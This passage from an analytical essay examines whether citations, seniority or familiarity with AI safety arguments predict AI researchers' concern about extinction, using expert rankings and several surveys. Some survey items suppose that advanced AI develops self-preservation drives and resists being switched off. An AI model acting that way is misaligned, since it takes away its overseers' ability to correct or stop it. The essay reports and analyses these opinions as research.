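Adding LeCun and Yudkowsky gives nine unconcerned experts and three concerned ones, or 27 pairings. By citations, Nye and Yampolskiy keep their combined 8 wins and both lose to LeCun, while Yudkowsky beats Pal, Montañez and Hadoux and loses to the other six. The concerned side now wins 11 of 27 pairings by citations, or 41%, compared with half before, and 12 of 27 by h-index. The means change far more. LeCun has 87% of the unconcerned group's citations and raises its mean to about 37,700, which is 13 times that of the concerned group.

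MacDonald had a reason for each addition. He mainly wanted to show that people with better records than Yudkowsky, whose record he thought equivalent to a middling professor's, disagree with him. The table supports that narrower point, since five of the eight unconcerned experts on Metafact have more citations than Yudkowsky. Both of the concerned experts do too. Yudkowsky also falls well short of Hirsch's benchmark for a "successful scientist". MacDonald dates the start of Yudkowsky's work to 2000, so an h-index of 13 in 2023 gives an m of a little under 0.6.

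But adding people whose rank and opinion are already well known is no way to test whether the two are related. LeCun was bound to rank first and Yudkowsky near the bottom. Someone else could just as reasonably have added Bengio. Kurtz (2025), in *Apocalypse Now?*, quotes a *New York Times* column by Stephen Witt that calls Bengio "the most-cited researcher alive, in any discipline" and reports that he has lost sleep over the thought of an AI designing a lethal pathogen. Adding Bengio as a concerned expert reverses the result. He wins all nine of his pairings, including the one with LeCun, and the concerned expert is then the more cited in 20 of the 36 pairings.

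Including Hinton raises the concerned side's share further. He has far more citations than Wang, so he wins at least eight of his nine pairings, and the ninth depends on whether he has more than LeCun. The concerned side then wins 28 or 29 of the 45 pairings, more than 60%.

| People on the list | Pairings won by the concerned side, by citations |
|---|---|
| The ten who answered | 8 of 16 |
| With LeCun and Yudkowsky | 11 of 27 |
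| With Bengio as well | 20 of 36 |
| With Hinton as well | 28 or 29 of 45 |

None of these four rows is the right one. The ten people who answered on Metafact are not a random sample of AI researchers either, because they chose to answer. But nobody picked them with the result in mind, which is an advantage over the longer lists. Larger surveys that split anonymous respondents by citations avoid the problem of famous names.

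### From citations to judgement

Even if a better sample showed that highly cited researchers worry less, that would matter only if citations were a decent guide to whose judgement about extinction to trust. There are several reasons to doubt that they are.

The h-index tends to rise with career length, so Hirsch recommended comparing people of different ages by m, which is the h-index divided by the number of years since their first publication. Bundy and Yampolskiy have almost the same h-index, 45 and 44. Bundy was already arguing with British defence scientists about Ronald Reagan's missile-defence plan in the 1980s, so his 45 took around forty years and his m cannot be much above 1. Yampolskiy began publishing in the 2000s, which puts his m at about 2 or higher. By this measure Yampolskiy, the most worried of the ten, is well ahead of Bundy, one of the most eminent sceptics. Using m would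 change other people's rankings too, and would probably help the youngest people on the list, most of whom were unconcerned.

Citation counts also depend on the size of a researcher's subfield, because citations come from people who write papers on related subjects. Until recently, few people wrote about AI safety. In his Metafact answer, Yampolskiy put the field's output at hundreds of papers a year, while the six AI venues in Grace's survey had more than 18,000 authors in a single year. Someone who spent the 2010s working on extinction risk therefore had few potential citers, and someone like Yudkowsky, who did most of his writing outside academic journals, had even fewer.

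Long author lists cause a different problem, because every author normally gets credit for all of a paper's citations, however many coauthors there are. To measure the effect, Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, took the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and compared their rankings by h-index with their rankings by scientific awards, such as Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards and membership of national academies. Averaged over the fields and two citation databases, the Kendall correlation between the rankings fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. In physics, on one of the databases, it fell from 0.34 in 2010 to zero in 2019, when the average highly cited physicist in their data had 952 coauthors per paper.

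AI papers seldom have author lists that long, but the decline was still there when Koltun and Hafner excluded everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors. The index did better when they divided each paper's citations equally among its authors before calculating it, so that a paper with 100 citations and ten authors gives each of them 10. This version had a correlation of 0.32 with awards in 2019, twice that of the ordinary h-index. Singhal and Karlapalem (2023), in *Analysis of h-index for research awards*, tested a related method on 3,000 authors in three fields and also found that it ranked award winners higher. MacDonald's figures use the ordinary h-index, which doesn't divide citations among authors.

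One should not read too much into the 0.16, because Koltun and Hafner looked only at people who were already among the most cited in their fields, and members of an elite are harder to rank than to tell from everyone else. The gap between an h-index of 67 and one of 9 surely reflects something about how colleagues regard the two people's work, but a gap between 45 and 44 does not. The choice of database can make a bigger difference than that. For the same 4,000 researchers, Koltun and Hafner counted 102 million citations in Scopus and 221 million in Google Scholar.

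Adjusting for age and field and dividing the credit among authors could in principle correct all these faults, but most of the citations would still be for work on other questions. Nye's record comes largely from work on learning technology, and Bundy's and Fahlman's from decades of work on how to make machines reason. Awards don't help, since committees give them for the same work. Such a record is weak evidence that a person knows what far more capable systems would do, or how governments and companies would handle them.

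Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy who thinks fears of extinction are misplaced, said in a Georgia Tech news release that "computer scientists often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology." He was criticising computer scientists who hold those fears, but if he is right, the criticism applies equally to the eight on Metafact who don't.

Counting only citations to work on AI risk would move Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky to the top of MacDonald's list and drop most of the others to nearly zero. But people who publish on extinction risk mostly take it seriously, so the ranking would measure concern twice, once as credibility and once as opinion. Ordinary citation counts, for all their faults, seem to avoid this problem, since it is not obvious how holding a particular view on extinction would help someone write a famous paper on computer vision.

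### The reply about perverse incentives

In a comment on MacAskill's post, Arepo mentioned a comparison, credited only to "one guy", that was probably MacDonald's ranking. Seth Herd replied that academic success has perverse incentives.

Herd did not say which incentives he had in mind, and his reply can be read in two ways. The milder reading is that universities reward people for publishing often on subjects their colleagues already work on, so success is a sign of productivity and a good choice of topic, not of wisdom about the future. That is plausible, and it fits the problems with the h-index. If that is all he meant, the opinions of highly cited people deserve neither more nor less weight than anyone else's.

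On the stronger reading, success pushes people towards dismissing the danger. A researcher whose grants and reputation depend on AI being a good thing has a motive to find it safe, and colleagues may think less of someone who talks about extinction. Highly cited researchers would then sound relaxed whether or not the danger was real. This would completely explain away a negative correlation, but it needs evidence that Herd did not offer. One could check whether researchers become less worried as their careers advance, or whether they speak differently after they retire. Herd could have cited Hinton, who left Google before he began warning the public, but one case is weak evidence, and Bengio has continued to warn while holding a university post.

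Either reading is a problem for people who are worried about extinction. They often cite the eminence of Hinton and Bengio, and Witt's column introduced Bengio's fears by citing his citation record. If academic success is irrelevant to the question, Bengio's is irrelevant too. Someone can consistently say that Bengio's arguments are good, or that he has studied the problem for years, but not that his citations make him worth hearing while Wang's and LeCun's don't matter.

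Discarding citations removes a piece of evidence against Herd's claim that people become more pessimistic the more seriously they think about the problem, but it adds no evidence for the claim. Herd based the claim on his reading of many individual opinions and surveys, and on his impression that optimists rarely deal with the strongest arguments for risk. Arepo answered that this was an argument from Herd's own authority. He said that other intelligent people have read the same long arguments and rejected them, and that an outsider has no reason to assume Herd understood them better.

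Herd may still be right that many optimists misunderstand the arguments. But using understanding as a measure of credibility requires a test that does not count disagreement as misunderstanding. Citation counts have other flaws, but ranking experts by them does not penalize disagreement in this way.

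## Citation rank and seniority in anonymous surveys

Anonymous surveys can compare hundreds of researchers instead of ten. Two older surveys, from 2012–13 and 2016, recorded academic standing, but both predate ChatGPT, so their respondents were judging much weaker systems. The first doesn't show that concern falls as citations rise, and the second doesn't show that the two are unrelated, though both are easy to misread that way. A 2023 survey comes closer to answering the question, because its organisers published answers about extinction split by citations and career length.

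### The hundred most-cited authors

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled researchers about the danger from AI while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, the book that brought that danger to a wide audience. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a question about the long-run effects of HLMI much like the one in Grace's later surveys. HLMI here meant a machine able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The worst of the five outcomes was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" for extinction and for any equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so the answers aren't about extinction alone.

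Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take their survey. The first had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, and the second had attended two Oxford meetings in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted these events. The third group was the membership of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth was 100 of the most-cited living AI authors in the Microsoft Academic Search database.

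| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
| Greek AI researchers | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| Philosophy-of-AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |

The most-cited authors' estimate of the probability of catastrophe was a third of the AGI group's and less than half that of the philosophy conference's participants. From those three figures alone, a reader would conclude that more prominent experts worry less.

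The Greek researchers' answers don't fit this reading. They weren't chosen for their citations, and most of them must have had far fewer than the hundred most-cited authors in the world. If high standing went with low concern, they should have been clearly more worried than the most-cited group, but they were slightly less so. The two-point difference means little in groups this small, since one person answering 60% instead of 0% would move either average by that much. The two groups also gave similar forecasts for the technology, with a median date of 2050 for an even chance of HLMI and a median probability of 5% that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years after that.

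Müller and Bostrom described the split as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That fits the philosophy conference, where few people did technical work, but it fits the AGI group badly, since they report that the vast majority of its members did. The AGI group differed from the most-cited authors more in outlook. Its members thought the field should return to pursuing general intelligence, and 46% of them listed copying a whole human brain in software among the most promising routes to HLMI, while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group also gave a median probability of 90% to machines greatly surpassing humans within thirty years of HLMI, compared with 50% among the most-cited. People who expect machines that powerful have more to fear and more to hope for, and the AGI group also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome (28% against 20%).

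The groups were also recruited differently. Those who had attended the conferences knew who was writing to them, and they replied far more often. The invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, which has "Dangers" in its subtitle, so researchers who found the subject silly could tell what the survey was about. One of them, Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known philosophical critic of AI who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 17 of the most-cited authors who had not replied, and two answered. On average these two expected HLMI sooner than the rest of their group, but Müller and Bostrom don't report how they answered on catastrophe.

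These groups differ in more than citations. The most-cited authors were also older than most academics, and many were American. A comparison within each group would have been more informative, and respondents' ratings of their own expertise could have been used to make one. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated themselves 5.85 on average for questions about the future of AI and 6.26 for technical work in AI. Müller and Bostrom didn't break down the other answers by these ratings, but they put the raw data online.

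The mixture of groups also affected the poll's best-known result, that experts see about a one in three chance of an "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. The most-cited authors put that chance at 21% and the Greek researchers at 19%, but the AGI group supplied 42% of all the answers. Even so, Dafoe and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave those two outcomes a combined chance of at least 15%. This is evidence that some eminent researchers were worried, but it isn't an estimate of extinction risk, because "on balance bad" could include outcomes such as mass unemployment.

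### Expected dates and expected harm

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed distinguished researchers honoured as Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and concluded that few experts see AI as a threat to humanity. But he had only asked them when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* breaks down the 80 answers: 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and therefore as no threat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote a reply to Etzioni with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was among the people warning about the danger.

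It would be just as wrong to cite the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers as evidence that standing and fear of extinction are unrelated, because its regression analyzed forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, not fear of extinction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 responses from 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of years a respondent expected before HLMI had a 50% chance of existing. The regression estimated how this outcome varied with each of five factors while holding the others fixed: citations, seniority (years since starting a PhD), gender, region of first degree, and question wording.

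| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (logarithm) | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Seniority | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| First degree in North America rather than Asia | 1.05 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |

The outcome is a logarithm, so a coefficient of −0.10 multiplies the expected wait by e^−0.10, or about 0.90. Grace's team standardised the inputs, which usually means that each coefficient describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. If so, researchers one standard deviation above average in citations expected a wait for HLMI about 10% shorter than otherwise similar colleagues did, and those one standard deviation above average in seniority expected a wait about 10% longer.

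Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The p-value of 0.45 means that if citations made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 45% of the time. That doesn't prove there is no effect, since the range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from a wait about 30% shorter to one about 17% longer. Citations and seniority also tend to rise together, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate. Where people studied mattered far more in the regression, with North Americans expecting the wait to be nearly three times as long as Asians did.

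These results are only about the dates respondents predicted. Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad HLMI would be, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, but they didn't split those answers by citations or seniority.

The dates can't replace the missing split, because they measure how fast someone expects the technology to improve, not what they expect it to do to people. A researcher may expect HLMI in ten years and think it will be easy to control, or expect it in eighty and think it will kill everyone. The surveys show little sign of a connection between the two, although one would make sense, since an early arrival leaves less time for safety work. In the 2012–13 poll, respondents from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors had almost the same median date for HLMI, 2048 and 2050, but the conference respondents gave catastrophe more than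 twice the probability.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) tested the connection directly, using a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at the same two conferences as in 2016. It regressed the dates 289 respondents expected for HLMI on factors including their citations and how good or bad they thought HLMI would be for humanity. The coefficient for how good or bad was −0.03 (standard error 0.12), so optimists and pessimists gave much the same dates. The coefficient for citations was 0.08 (standard error 0.11). The 2016 estimate had the opposite sign, as one would expect if both were mostly noise. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was only 2%, and the paper did not split this by citations either.

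### Extinction answers split by standing

Grace's team published the missing comparison for the 2023 survey in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts' web page about the results. A table near the end gives the share of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Respondents | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
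| All participants | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

AI Impacts concludes that seniority made little difference to these answers, and for citations this looks right. The share of researchers who saw at least a 5% chance of disaster is six points lower among those with at least 10,000 citations than among those with at least 100, which is the direction MacDonald's argument predicts. But the most-cited researchers were about as likely as participants in general to see that much risk. If the figures all describe the same population, people with fewer than 100 citations must have been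 less worried than those with more, so concern doesn't simply fall as citations rise.

The citation figures probably come from only a few people. Grace and colleagues looked up citations and PhD dates for a random sample of 369 respondents, and these rows presumably come from that sample. AI Impacts doesn't give the size of each group, but 56.3% is 9 people out of 16, and a sample of 369 might well include only about 16 researchers with 10,000 citations. If one person in a group of 16 changed their answer, the share would move by six points, as much as the whole fall. The rows also overlap, since someone with 20,000 citations counts in all three citation groups, which makes the groups look more alike than separate bands would.

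The pattern for years in the current field is steadier, and it is the best evidence in any of these surveys that more experienced researchers worry less. Respondents had a median of five years in their area of AI, so about half or slightly more had at least five years. For the overall share to be 57.8%, around 61% of those with less than five years must have given disaster at least a 5% chance, about 13 points more than the 48% among those with twenty years or more. The gap may reflect what people learn over a long career, including how often earlier hopes for AI failed, or it may reflect a generational difference unrelated to learning. Either way, nearly half of the most experienced group still saw a real chance of disaster. The fall is also smaller when experience is measured from the start of a PhD, which should track much the same thing.

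The 5% threshold is awkward because 5% was also the median answer. Researchers who answered 4% count as unconcerned, and those who answered 5% are grouped with those who answered 90%. Two groups could therefore have identical shares in the table even if one was far more worried. About a tenth of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, but the table doesn't show whether highly cited researchers were more or less common among them.

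Grace and colleagues also compared sectors and regions. On the question about AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median was 5% in both universities and industry. It was also 5% among people who took their first degree in North America or Europe, but 10% among those who took it in Asia. On the HLMI question, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all these groups, so the medians show a regional difference with only one of the two wordings.

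### What a regression would add

Region could distort the citation figures if highly cited researchers are more likely to have studied in North America. A regression like the 2016 one would help, but with the stated probability of an extremely bad outcome in place of the expected date. It would include citations, years since starting a PhD, years in the field, region, sector and gender. The citation coefficient would then measure how concern varies with citations among researchers with similar careers and backgrounds, and show whether the lower concern among veterans is related to academic success. Using the rank of each answer instead of the raw percentage would stop a few very high estimates from dominating the result.

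The 369 respondents with known citation counts are a large enough sample to detect a strong relationship. If citations and concern were unrelated, Kendall's tau would fall within about 0.07 of zero 95% of the time. A correlation of −0.30, the value for MacDonald's ten experts, would be far outside that range. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues say they checked these background facts against respondents' views on when HLMI would arrive and how it would turn out, and that most had minimal influence. They give no coefficients, but a correlation with citations near −0.30 would be hard to reconcile with that description.

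Eminent researchers are less likely to reply to surveys, and a regression can't recover the opinions of people who didn't reply. In 2023, those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general, or roughly one in ten. People in industry were 61% as likely. The earlier surveys had the same problem. In 2016, the non-respondents that Grace and colleagues checked averaged 4,528 citations, against 2,741 for respondents. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found an average h-index of 19.7 for non-respondents and 14.4 for respondents.

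These gaps distort the comparison only if worry affects response rates more among highly cited researchers than among others. Suppose that less-cited researchers replied regardless of their views, but that worried researchers with 1,000 citations were twice as likely to respond as unworried ones. The true share behind the 59% in the table would then be 42%, and the survey would show almost no difference between the groups when the real gap was more than 15 points. If worried researchers with 1,000 citations were instead half as likely to respond, the true share would be 74%, and the most cited researchers would be the most worried. The vague wording of the invitation makes a bias that large unlikely in either direction, but a smaller one could still hide or create a gap of a few points.

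## Knowledge of AI safety as a measure of credibility

People who distrust citation counts usually judge expertise by knowledge of the arguments about extinction. They consider a famous computer scientist who has never studied those arguments an amateur on the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes Yampolskiy's comparison: "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert."

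The proposal is reasonable, since in most subjects people prefer a specialist's opinion to that of an eminent expert in a neighboring field. The Metafact answers suggest why this might matter here. Fahlman's answer, for example, did not address instrumental convergence, the standard reply to his argument. Anyone who had read an introduction to AI safety would have known of this reply, even if they found it unconvincing.

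It is hard to measure who knows the arguments about AI safety without just measuring who accepts them. Field tried to do this by asking AI experts which AI safety concepts they knew.

### What 111 experts knew

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those invited had published papers at NeurIPS. The others were about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a programme for people starting out in AI safety research. A year of professional work in machine learning was enough to count as an expert, which is a fairly low bar. Field ran the survey as an ERA fellow, and the fellowship funded it and supplied most of the participating safety researchers. Field warns that scepticism about AI safety could be as harmful as scepticism about climate science, but also warns against undue alarm.

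Respondents said how well they knew eight terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms included "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to keep checking AI systems more capable than themselves, and "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

| AI safety term | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or a fair amount |
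|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is one of the main ideas in AI safety, but only 21% of the experts Field surveyed knew it well or a fair amount. Another 16% knew it a little, and the remaining 63% knew at most its name. Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of it, but that figure leaves out the 16% and those who knew only the name.

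Someone can understand an idea without knowing the term for it. 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data, though many of them must do this every week. Likewise, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Fewer than half as many knew that term at least fairly well.

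The statement about drives was one of nine that respondents rated. Field based the nine on objections to safety arguments that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect self-preservation drives and to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

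About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The 78% figure therefore shows wide support for taking the subject seriously, but it is weak evidence of how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. None of the nine statements mentions extinction or asks for a probability.

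The safety researchers stood apart from everyone else on some statements and not on others. These are average ratings, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
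| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Of the four gaps between safety researchers and academics, the narrowest was on self-preservation drives. Both groups mostly agreed that such drives are somewhat likely, and disagreed far more about whether people could still turn the machine off. If sceptics doubted the risk because they had missed the idea of instrumental convergence, the gap on self-preservation drives should have been the widest.

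The safety researchers' averages, including those for the five statements not shown here, are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Even a large gap in the table could look quite different with seven other researchers.

### How familiarity was related to concern

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so people who knew the idea were somewhat less dismissive of the risk, as the proposal predicts. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but a correlation of −0.23 means differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. With a sample of this size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about −0.4.

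A rough calculation from the group averages also suggests that the seven safety researchers account for about half of the correlation or more, if they knew the term at least fairly well, as one would expect. To that extent, the correlation only reflects the fact that people who work on AI safety worry about it.

Field also compared people who knew a term at least fairly well with those who did not. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. In a group of around 20 people, that gap is two or three people. The gap was wider for scalable oversight. Of those who knew that term, 15% thought people can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

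Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. The data are consistent with this, but also with scepticism leading to unfamiliarity, since people who find the whole idea implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms. Someone who judges credibility by knowledge of how current systems work could therefore cite the same survey as evidence that more credible experts worry less.

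### Specialists compared with the field

In February 2026, a larger group of specialists estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The closest question in Grace's 2023 survey was about AI causing such an outcome within 100 years, and the answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14%.

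The least worried of the 59 specialists answered 5%, which made them as worried as the typical AI researcher. This is the clearest evidence that people who know the arguments best are more concerned than the rest of the field.

But the summit's question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war, pandemics and any other cause of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. It did not define disempowerment, and respondents interpreted the term differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought might not even make the future bad. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, and some respondents would give a much lower figure for that.

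The specialists also disagreed widely with each other, despite years of study. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 gave 70% or more.

The guest list is a bigger problem. A commenter on the published results objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas, and guessed that these ideas represent perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser agreed that the group was selected in this way, as one would expect at an event about existential risk. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms but do not expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend such a summit. They too have spent years studying the dangers of AI, so any summary of specialist opinion depends heavily on whether they are counted as specialists.

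### Researchers who had thought about it more

Grace's 2023 survey asked ordinary AI researchers, rather than a selected group, how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ranged from "very little", such as someone who can't remember thinking about it, to "a great deal", for someone with a particular interest in the subject. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

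According to AI Impacts, respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as respondents as a whole. If concern depended on knowing the arguments, this group should have been less worried. Researchers evidently don't need to study the arguments to see a real risk, and their worry is equally hard to blame on studying them too long.

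Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. On the separate question about HLMI, the two groups had these medians:

| Long-run effect of HLMI on humanity | Had thought less | Had thought more |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 15% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

People who had thought more gave the same median probability to an extremely bad outcome. The largest differences were in the good outcomes, as they thought an extremely good outcome more likely and a moderately good one less likely. This pattern looks less like pessimism than like the view of the AGI conference group in the 2012–13 poll, who also expected the technology to have larger effects, both good and bad.

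Grace's team also published a comparison with a much larger gap, in which 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. If the median in the table is right, the 71% must be a mistake, because a group whose median answer is 5% cannot have 71% of its answers above 10%. It is safer to say, as AI Impacts does, that people who had thought more gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers". Grace and colleagues likewise report in the journal version that these respondents considered extremely bad outcomes more likely.

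The median rises from 5% among researchers who had thought very little about the subject to 9% among those who had thought about it a lot, and to 25% among people who work on it. The first increase is small and doesn't appear on the HLMI question. The second accounts for most of the rise, but it is also where self-selection would probably matter most.

### Learning and joining

There are two simple explanations for why specialists worry more. Studying the arguments may raise people's concern, because the arguments are good or at least persuasive. Or people who are already concerned may be more likely to study them.

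A selection effect alone could produce a large gap. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 AI researchers are worried about extinction, and that 10% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others go into AI safety. The field then has 30 worried specialists and 7 unworried ones, so 81% of specialists are worried, compared with 30% of all 1,000 researchers. This gap appears without anyone changing their mind, and it would be the same whether the danger was real or not.

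The calculation is shorter with odds. The odds that a researcher is worried are 3 to 7. Worried researchers are ten times as likely to become specialists, so the odds that a specialist is worried are ten times as high, or 30 to 7.

The same method can be used to estimate how strong selection would have to be to explain the summit's results. In Grace's survey, about a tenth of AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at least a 25% chance, so the ratio of these researchers to the rest was about 1 to 9. At the summit, at least half of the respondents gave 25% or more, a ratio of about 1 to 1. If selection alone explained the difference, researchers with such high estimates would need to be about nine times as likely as their colleagues to be at the summit. This figure is rough because the two surveys asked different questions, but a ratio of nine is easy to believe for a job that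 consists of preventing such an outcome.

Learning could produce the same figures. If the 37 specialists had joined the field regardless of their views, about 11 would have been worried when they arrived. For 30 to be worried later, 19 of the other 26 would have had to change their minds. A single survey of specialists can't show how many were already worried when they joined and how many became worried afterward.

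Herd expected it to become clear over time whether specialists' fears were mistaken, because mistaken fears should fade. Some specialists may well lose their fears, but they may then leave the field. If 10 of the 30 worried specialists become convinced that the danger is small and stay, the share who are worried falls from 81% to 54%. If the same 10 leave, it falls only to 74%, so a survey of those who remain misses most of the change. Arepo offered to bet that specialists in climate change, biological threats, national defence and many other fields are also unusually pessimistic about their own subject, and seldom leave after becoming less pessimistic.

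Herd offered his own history as evidence for the other side. He describes himself as an optimist who became steadily more pessimistic after making alignment his full-time work, which is what we would expect if people grow more worried as they learn about the subject. His case shows that this happens, but not how often, or how many people have become more optimistic instead.

A better test would record people's opinions before they enter the field. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then ask winners and losers for their estimates of extinction risk a year later. The two groups would have started out equally worried, so any difference would come from the fellowship.

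### What happens when people hear the arguments

Field's survey included a small experiment. Halfway through, respondents read one of four randomly chosen passages: an argument about alignment by Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and even strongly contrasting passages produced similar responses. With 87 people divided among four passages, the experiment could have detected only a large difference between their effects. The result counts against the idea that one good explanation would change sceptical researchers' minds, though a few minutes of reading is little exposure to the arguments.

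At an event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections and questions to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered a question before and after the event. The question came from Grace's survey and concerned future AI advances, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

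The audience arrived worried. Before the event the median answer was in the 40–60% range, and afterwards it was in the 60–80% range. Respondents chose from seven ranges, which makes the median jumpy, and the mean rose by less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and 6 went down. The change depended on how much people had already heard or read about the subject:

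| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Concern rose most among newcomers, and none of them became less concerned. This fits the claim that encountering the arguments raises concern. People who already knew the subject well had less to learn, so it would make sense for their views to change less. The fall in concern among experts is weak evidence because it comes from two people, and respondents judged their own expertise.

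However, if hearing the arguments for the first time raises estimates by about 12 points, people who had heard them long ago should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and estimates before the event. After the event, greater familiarity was significantly correlated with lower estimates (a rank correlation of −0.25), the opposite of Herd's claim.

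This may be because the effect of a talk fades within weeks, or because people who keep reading find counterarguments that cancel it. The newcomers may also have been unusual, since people who know little about AI risk but go to an evening lecture based on a book with that title are probably worried already. Kestin and Soares did not question people again later, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

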